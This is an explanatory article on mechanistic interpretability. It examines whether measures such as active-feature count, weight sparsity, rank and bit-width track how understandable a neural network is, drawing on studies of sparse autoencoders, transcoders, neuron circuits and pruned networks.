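# When a neural network counts as interpretable: sparsity, rank and bit-width as criteria

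## What makes a network interpretable, and what the measures count

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers. It multiplies the list by a table of other numbers, applies a simple function to the result, and repeats these last two steps through many layers until it produces an output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers in the tables by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. In a large language model the tables hold billions of numbers, and looking up any one of them doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

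Researchers have often reduced some aspect of a network and called the result more interpretable. They let fewer parts of the network switch on for any one input, cut connections between parts, restrict the matrices to fewer independent directions, or store each number in fewer bits. Much of the appeal of these reductions is that they are easy to measure, but whether they help anyone understand the network depends on what each measure counts and on what "interpretable" means.

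### Weights, activations and features

The entries of the tables are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers that pass through it, and they change with every input. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the memory it works on. Like a program, the weights are a finite description of what happens on every input, which makes them worth reading because there are far too many possible inputs to go through. But a weight means nothing to a reader who does not know what the activations at its two ends represent, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for.

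The counterpart of a variable is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Features are harder to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not. The paper loosely adopts the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network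 would reliably dedicate a neuron (one coordinate of a layer's activations), and notes that this is slightly circular. Researchers who use different definitions will count different numbers of features in the same network.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation, in which a network holds more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

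Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also reads as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two directions. The network's next step replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s as long as few features are present at once. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so networks with more dimensions can represent many more features with little interference.

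But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap or outnumber the neurons. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, defines superposition by the directions of the features, without reference to neurons.

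### Taking a network apart

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here a is the vector of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and each zᵢ is how strongly that entry is active. The dictionary entries are called latents. They usually far outnumber the layer's neurons, and training pushes almost every zᵢ to zero on any given input. The number of nonzero zᵢ is the active-feature count, or L0. On the word "Paris", for instance, a latent for French cities and another for capital letters might be active, and the rest inactive.

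Any given latent may or may not match a feature that people would recognise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that anyone who uses an SAE accepts the theory that features are rarely active and combine by addition. The SAE will still return a dictionary if this theory is wrong for some part of a network.

These dictionaries can contain millions of features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a 2024 report of as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. At a minute per feature, one person reading nonstop would need more than sixty years to get through them, so researchers use another language model instead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a typical procedure to neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is given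 the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a description, such as "planning verbs". Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages into the ten where the neuron is active and the ten where it is inactive. Guessing would get about half of them right; the average score over 100 randomly chosen neurons was 0.866. This automated interpretability score measures how well a description predicts where a neuron or latent is active, but not what the network does with that activity.

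Researchers test what a part of a network does by ablating it, which means removing it, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observing what changes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, build a score on ablation and apply it to single weights. They set one weight to zero, find where in a text the network's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that picks out those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. On its own, this test would reward vague rules, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover all the lost performance and explain nothing. They therefore reject rules that cover more than half of the text, and require that restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the rule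 applies recovers little.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe one in a network that OpenAI trained on Python code. The network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and a neighbouring neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another) uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar single channels, and 9 edges, which are nonzero weights between them. Across their tasks,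 Gao and colleagues found that the behaviour persisted when they replaced everything outside the circuits with its average, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuits and kept the rest.

### The network, the decomposition and the explanation

People apply the word "interpretable" to at least three things: the network itself, including its weights; a decomposition, which divides the network or its activations into parts; and an explanation, the sentence or diagram that a reader ends up with. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. An SAE whose latents score well is a readable decomposition, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues changed the network itself, which made training much less efficient. The explanation "planning verbs" is clear whether or not it is true of the neuron.

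A decomposition can also be simple without describing how the network's own weights compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, objects that many current methods replace a layer with simpler functions of a different form, which makes the account hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. The study's own method divides the weights directly and sets four requirements: (1) the parts must add up to the original weights; (2) as few as possible should matter on any one input; (3) removing any combination of the parts that do not matter must leave the output intact; and (4) each part should involve as little machinery as possible. Only the second and fourth requirements concern smallness. The first and third tie the parts to the network, and a count of active parts does not show whether they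 are met.

An explanation can also match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match as well. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 networks from each procedure, and all 600 exceeded 96% accuracy. Someone who believes that a counting network sorts will therefore predict nearly all of its answers, despite being wrong about how it produces them.

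A network is interpretable to the extent that a person, with stated tools and effort, can not only correctly predict what it does but also explain why. The tools and effort must be stated because nearly anything is interpretable to someone with unlimited time.

### Definitions and proxies

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and he distinguished several senses of the term. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it can be proved to converge to a unique solution. Lipton treated post-hoc explanations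 separately, since they are given after the fact and may be plausible but misleading. He concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his categories and calls interpretability ill-defined.

Lipton also noticed two versions of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves is too large to memorise, yet each prediction takes only about twenty yes-or-no questions. In a neural network, the number of nonzero weights bears on the size of the whole model and the number of active features bears on the work for one input, so a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

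These numbers are proxies for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to give an explanation or presentation that a person can understand. It therefore depends on a person as well as a model, whereas a count of nonzero weights depends only on the model. In their view, a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding, for instance by having them work out a model's output from an explanation. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) ranks such measures as the least direct kind of evidence. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit as their main metric and call it "only a proxy for interpretability". They also spent about a researcher-day on each of three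 circuits to check by hand that the small ones made sense.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored examples). The same problem arises with neural networks, because "sparse" can describe at least three things about a network.

### Three kinds of sparsity, rank and bit-width

Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. The average number of active features per input, called the average L0, is the sum of the features' frequencies, so a million features that are each active on one input in ten thousand give an average L0 of 100. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Activation sparsity does not guarantee circuit sparsity, because a rarely active feature may still affect thousands of others when it is active.

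Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero. If we treat the network's own neurons and channels as the features, weight sparsity also makes the circuits sparse. Another way to get sparse circuits is to train SAEs so that their latents have few connections, but weight sparsity is the most straightforward way to be sure that the connections are really absent. In the sparsest networks of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, as is about one activation in four wherever they enforce activation sparsity. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its blocks, counts as dense by their standard because almost all of its weights are nonzero.

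The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. A rank-one matrix, the smallest part that Bushnaq and colleagues use, measures the input along one direction and writes the result along one direction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but if its rank is 8, it can be written as the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. Neither rank nor bit-width counts zeros, so the full matrix may still contain none.

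Bit-width is the number of bits that store each weight or activation. With b bits a number can take 2ᵇ different values, so one bit allows two values and four bits allow sixteen. Quantization reduces bit-width by rounding each number to a permitted value. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.25, a weight of 0.7391 becomes 0.75. A quantized network can still have all its connections and full-rank weight matrices.

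Four small matrices are enough to make the measures disagree.

```
identity      all ones      plus and minus     single entry

1 0 0 0       1 1 1 1       1  1  1  1         0.7391 0 0 0
0 1 0 0       1 1 1 1       1 -1  1 -1         0      0 0 0
0 0 1 0       1 1 1 1       1  1 -1 -1         0      0 0 0
0 0 0 1       1 1 1 1       1 -1 -1  1         0      0 0 0
```

| Matrix | Output for the input (3, 1, 4, 1) | Nonzero entries | Rank | Bits per entry |
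|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (3, 1, 4, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All ones | (9, 9, 9, 9) | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus and minus ones | (9, 5, −1, −1) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Single entry | (2.2173, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 14, to four decimals |

The single-entry matrix is the simplest by number of nonzero entries, followed by the identity. By rank, the identity ties for last, and the matrix of ones, which has no zeros, ties with the single-entry matrix for simplest. The single-entry matrix is the most complicated of the four by bits per entry, because distinguishing ten thousand values between 0 and 1 takes 14 bits. That figure depends on how the values are encoded. The matrix contains only two distinct values, so one could list them once and then use one bit per entry to indicate which applies. A fair comparison would also have to count the bits needed for the list, as description length does.

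The count of nonzero entries also depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible transformation to a word embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A suitable rotation of the plus-and-minus matrix's outputs, undone in the same way, turns the matrix into twice the identity. The number of nonzero entries falls from sixteen to four, while the rank stays at four and the network computes the same function. Counting zeros therefore makes most sense where the architecture singles out certain coordinates, as it does when a layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately.

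A reader could describe any of the four matrices in one sentence. The identity copies its input, the matrix of ones sets every output to the sum of the inputs, and the matrix with a single nonzero entry shrinks one input and discards the rest. The plus-and-minus matrix computes the sum and three contrasts between pairs of inputs. It scores no better than the identity on any of the three measures, yet a reader who has seen it before will recognise it at a glance, while one who has not may need a few minutes to work it out. It is unclear whether any of these measures can predict how well a reader will understand a matrix.

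## How many features are active on one input

The argument for a low active-feature count is that if only a few latents are active on an input, a reader has only a few to inspect. If each latent also has a single meaning, the reader can learn it once and rely on it everywhere. And if the active latents together account for what the network does, understanding them all gives the reader an explanation. L0 measures only the number of active latents. An SAE can reach a low L0 with latents that have no single meaning, or that reproduce the network's outputs through a computation the network doesn't use.

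### How a TopK autoencoder sets the count

Early SAEs for language models controlled the count indirectly. Their training objective added a penalty on the total size of the latents' activations, and researchers adjusted the strength of the penalty until L0 came out about right. The penalty had a side effect, which was to shrink every activation towards zero, including those that should have been large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which fixes the count at a chosen number k. For an activation vector a, the SAE does the following:

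1. It subtracts a constant vector b from a.
2. It multiplies the result by an encoder matrix, which gives every latent a score.
3. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. It multiplies each surviving score by that latent's direction, adds up the results, and adds b back.

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimize the squared distance between a and the output. This objective doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful, but researchers hope that the latents that best satisfy it will be.

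*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that a language model might represent the word "Canada" as a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Suppose these have strengths of 4.0, 2.5, 0.7 and 0.2 (invented numbers) along perpendicular directions. With k = 3, the SAE drops "noun" and loses 0.2% of the vector's squared length. With k = 2, it also drops "starts with C" and loses 2.3%. With k = 1, it keeps only "country" and loses 30%. The SAE drops the smallest features first, but they may not be the least important. For example, "starts with C" matters more than "North America" if the model is about to spell the word out.

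Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4. They fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of an SAE with n latents, k of them active, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not contain n, so by this formula some error remains however large the dictionary grows. Putting numbers in gives approximately:

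| Active latents (k) | Error with 1 million latents | Error with 16 million latents | Error with unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With a million latents, cutting the number active on each input, k, from 128 to 8 raises the error from 0.28 to 0.47, and making the dictionary sixteen times larger removes only about a third of that increase. The formula applies only while k is much smaller than the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

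The last column is also an extrapolation that cannot hold in principle. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, by giving each possible activation vector its own latent. They call this solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting", although its count and error would be the best possible.

### Whether a short list is easy to read

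A count of 32 applies to one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, so with k = 32 a passage involves 2,048 latent activations at that layer. They consider it wasteful that TopK assigns 32 latents to every token, whether it is a comma or a person's name. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number of latents per token is fixed.

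The reader also needs a description of every latent that could activate, and the largest SAE trained by Gao and colleagues has 16 million latents. Some latents are dead, meaning that they have stopped activating. Up to 90% died when Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent it, and 7% died in their largest SAE after they changed the training. They also report that only 12 million latents were live in the 34-million-latent dictionary from 2024, so "34 million interpretable features" was a considerable overstatement. L0 does not depend on the size of the dictionary, so it does not measure how much description the whole dictionary requires.

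Whether having fewer active latents makes each one easier to understand depends on the test. Gao and colleagues tried three on SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. In the first, a program looked for short word patterns that predicted when a latent was active. The patterns predicted this best for SAEs with many latents and a low k, the number of latents active at once. The second test measured how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, and a higher k improved the results. The third removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. A higher k helped here too, by making each latent's effects more specific. The trends in the second and third tests reversed at k = 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

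The number of active latents that gives the neatest descriptions of when latents are active is too low for finding known concepts and isolating effects. The descriptions can also be misleading. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" received a high automated score because the scoring method gave too little weight to places where the description wrongly predicted activity. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as latents become rarer and more specific.

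### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for French cities, and a larger SAE has separate latents for Paris, Lyon and Marseille. The word "Lyon" activates one latent in either SAE, so L0 is unchanged, but the reader now has three descriptions to learn instead of one. If the network treats the three cities alike, the larger dictionary also hides this. Splitting isn't always a fault, since the network may well distinguish Paris from Lyon for some purposes, but we can't tell from L0 which case applies. Splitting without limit produces the SAE with a latent for every activation vector.

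Absorption does more damage because it makes a latent's description false. For example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the feature "the word *short*" is. An SAE that represents both faithfully needs two active latents on "short". It can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent off. The reconstruction is as good as before, and L0 falls by one on that word. But the latent labelled "starts with S" is now inactive on "short" and on any other word whose latent has absorbed that direction, so someone who used it to find all the words beginning with S would miss some of them.

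*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries. Absorption results directly from rewarding a low count of active latents, because a faithful pair of latents is penalized more than an unfaithful pair.

### When the count is wrong

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values, plot the reconstruction error of each, and prefer whichever type of SAE has the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is a mistake because L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features active in the network. They tested this with artificial data, for which they knew the true features.

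Their smallest experiment had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct solution but trained it at an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and its latents for the other four features all acquired a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, the component was negative. They suggest that, in a language model, this would give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

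A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the SAE has no latent to spare for feature A on inputs where feature B is active. A has strength 1 when it is present, which is on a fraction q of all inputs and a fraction p of those that contain B. The constant b supplies A at its average level, q. If the latent for B includes an extra amount c of A's direction, the expected squared error along that direction is

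p(1 − q − c)² + (1 − p)(q + c)²

The reconstruction error is smallest when the latent for B includes A at strength c = p − q, where p is the share of inputs with B that also have A, and q is the share of all inputs that have A. This error is (p − q)² lower than with a pure latent for B. If A is present on 40% of all inputs but 60% of those with B, the best strength is 0.2. If A is present on only 20% of those with B, the best strength is −0.2. A pure latent is optimal only when A and B are independent, and features of language seldom are.

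The effect was large in a bigger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower error at that L0 would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. The researchers also proved that when L0 is below the true count, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training will not settle on it, wherever it starts.

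Too high a count also mixed features, but did less harm. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. If these results carry over to language models, a researcher who is unsure of the right count should err on the high side, contrary to a preference for sparsity.

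Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. Latents that share components point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true count. On Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, the count chosen this way matched the one at which SAE latents did best at classification tasks. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The agreement between two quite different measures is fairly good evidence. However, the main experiments gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, and it's uncertain whether a language model has a single correct count in the same sense.

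### SAEs on random networks

If SAE latents reveal what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should look less interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions, including the model before training and versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on all the networks, so L0 could not differ between trained and random ones.

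They then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scoring method could still give low scores. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector in place of each word every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

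The likely explanation is that text is already sparse before any network processes it, because most words are rare, and a random network largely preserves the differences between words. An SAE can then find a latent that is active on one particular word, which makes the latent easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but in random networks the latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

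Heap and colleagues accept that some latents of trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, and that an SAE on a random network may be correctly describing that network's trivial computation. They also mention two cases in which trained networks did better than random ones: one-layer language models, and networks trained on chess games, where useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare. But an SAE can achieve both a low count and a good automated score on a network that has learned nothing, so neither can establish what a trained network has learned. Establishing that requires comparing the network with a random one or testing what the latents do.

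### Whether the parts add up

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* uses "error term" for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce. Descriptions of the latents do not cover this part. When Arora and colleagues compared circuits, they followed the usual practice of including the error term in a circuit if its effect was large enough. A circuit can therefore be small partly because one of its parts is an unexplained remainder.

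How much the remainder matters depends on how one measures it. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE. By a common score, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well. They preferred to compare the altered model with language models trained using less compute, and found that it predicted as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

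A more serious problem is that the parts may give the right output by a method the network does not use. An SAE describes activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead predicts the output of a layer's MLP (the block that contains its neurons) from the MLP's input, so its latents stand in for the computation itself. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he describes as a very preliminary note, the network computes the absolute value of each number in its input. The obvious solution uses two latents per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a transcoder easily finds it. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder acquired a latent for that input alone, which could replace the three otherwise needed, although the network does not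 treat that input specially. The extra latent appeared only when the data contained repeats and the training rewarded sparsity.

Researchers have also built transcoders that span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can write to every later layer. This avoids listing the same feature again at each layer, and it makes circuits much smaller. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the method on a two-layer network whose weights the researchers had set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

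(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This neuron outputs 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, so that it outputs 1 only if both XORs are true. The network therefore needs two steps.

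The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected inputs on which one of the XORs is false and cancelled the corresponding results. Removing the second-layer neuron from the real network makes the answer disappear, yet a reader of this circuit would conclude that the network looks up its answer in one step. An ordinary transcoder, trained separately for each layer's input and output, recovered both steps.

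The sparsity penalty favours using one latent that writes to several layers over using a separate latent for each. Once a latent is active in the first layer, letting it write to later layers too adds little or nothing to the penalty. Some versions penalise the size of a latent's outputs, joined into one long vector. In these versions, the penalty for one latent writing equally to four layers is twice the penalty for writing to one, whereas four separate latents would incur four times the penalty.

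The evidence from real language models is weaker. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way did not show this imbalance. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2b completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, but the cross-layer transcoder appeared to have no counterpart, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer version might be right, since nobody knows how Gemma actually completes the passage.

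A commenter on the original write-up objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. The objection is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs, though it can't be tested here because the network was built for only these 16 inputs. It is less persuasive for someone who wants to check whether a model reasons its way to an answer or has memorised it.

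### One component per input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only one component is active on each input, the lowest possible count, but the explanation is worthless. Someone could divide a network's weights by inventing a separate component for every input in the dataset. On its own input, each component gives exactly the same output as the full network and is the only one that counts as active. A final component, which never counts as active, contains whatever is needed to make the components add up to the original weights.

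Suppose a network has a single weight matrix, which doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second. If the dataset contains only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), the outputs are (2, 3) and (2, 6).

```
network     component P     component Q     remainder

2 0         2 0             2 0             -2 0
0 3         3 0             6 0             -9 3
```

Component P turns (1, 1) into (2, 3), and component Q turns (1, 2) into (2, 6), so each is correct on its own input. Neither uses the second coordinate, even though the network triples it. On a new input such as (2, 1), the network outputs (4, 3), while P would output (4, 6) and Q would output (4, 12), and nothing in the decomposition indicates which to use. A decomposition that matches the network has one component that doubles the first coordinate and another that triples the second. It needs two components on each input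 in the dataset, while P and Q are used one at a time, so counting active components ranks it as the worse explanation.

Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that removing any combination of inactive components leave the output unchanged. On the input (1, 1), P alone gives (2, 3), and so do all three components together. But P and Q without the remainder give (4, 9), and P with the remainder gives (0, −3). Removing only Q or only the remainder changes the output, so they do not count as inactive. The genuine components pass this test. On the input (1, 0), for instance, the component that triples the second input contributes nothing, so removing it does not change the output.

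The requirement also means that explanations of different inputs can be combined. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. It is unclear how strictly to apply this requirement. A large network has a little interference almost everywhere, so someone who searches hard enough may find a combination in which the interference adds up and changes the output, even if the decomposition is otherwise sound. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the combinations that people are likely to use in practice.

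### Neurons as an alternative

Many researchers adopted sparse dictionaries because they believed a network's own neurons were too tangled to be worth studying. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has more than 14,000 neurons in each layer. Their activation function almost never outputs an exact zero, so by a literal count nearly all of them are active on every token. Arora and colleagues instead compared the number of parts needed to account for a particular behaviour.

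Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked, and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons nearly preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those 200 instead nearly eliminated it. Circuits of SAE latents did no better at the same size.

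Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, for two reasons. They used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons' activations together, instead of the activations themselves. This alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a noisier method of estimating effects. The active-feature count can be a bad guide to the size of an explanation, because neurons, nearly all of which are active, gave circuits as small as those from a representation in which almost nothing is active.

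Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Similar circuit sizes also do not imply that each neuron is as easy to describe as each latent. They ask anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary to compare it with neurons, a comparison often missing from earlier studies of circuits.

### What sparse dictionaries have found

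The case for sparse dictionaries is strongest where researchers have tested latents by intervening on them or comparing them with something else. In Gao and colleagues' classification tests, single latents did substantially better than single coordinates of the activations, although the SAE was trained without the labels. Removing a latent from GPT-2 small had an effect spread over the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for a coordinate. But Gao and colleagues also report that many latent activations, especially for GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning.

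The latents for lists of present-tense verbs in Gemma-2-2b passed a stricter check. The researchers generated 20 new prompts with such lists and 20 without. The latents were active in the expected places on only 11 of the 20 prompts with lists, and on none of the others. Reversing the latents made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The description "present-tense verbs" thus correctly predicted the effect of an intervention and, in part, the latents' activity on new text.

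Other findings have held up when tested with a different method. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an intermediate step in which the model represents Texas. Cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps, which might raise doubts about the steps they do report. Arora and colleagues repeated the study on a different model, using neurons rather than a dictionary. From 257 neurons with large effects they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state.

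Arora and colleagues note that methods starting from labelled examples often do better than SAEs at detecting or steering a known concept. But these methods need someone to name the concept first, and the researchers who found the verb latents did so while studying how a model memorises a licence.

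## How many connections a network has

A feature with one clear meaning is still hard to fit into an explanation if it affects thousands of others. Removing connections leaves fewer effects to trace. If a neuron reads from four channels and writes to three, a reader can inspect all seven nonzero weights, and each zero weight rules out a direct influence. Researchers either prune a dense network, removing weights after training and usually training a little more to recover lost performance, or limit the number of nonzero weights during training itself. The evidence that this helps people understand the network is much stronger for the second method.

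### Pruned networks

Pruning began as a way to reduce the storage and computation that networks need. By 2019 researchers could remove about 90% of the weights of many networks without losing accuracy. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether the surplus weights had been obscuring a simpler structure, in which case pruning should make a network easier to interpret. But pruning might also make a network harder to interpret, by forcing it to represent its concepts with fewer weights.

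They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. To measure interpretability, they used images in which every pixel has labels for concepts such as colours, textures and objects. For each unit, they marked the regions where it was unusually active and compared them with the regions that had a given label. If the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area, the unit counted as a detector for that concept.

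The number of detectors hardly changed until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, and then it declined along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected a concept, and about 70% of those detected the same one as before. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network doesn't need for accuracy don't affect its interpretability either. But they only tested what single units respond to, so they couldn't have measured the benefit of having fewer connections to trace.

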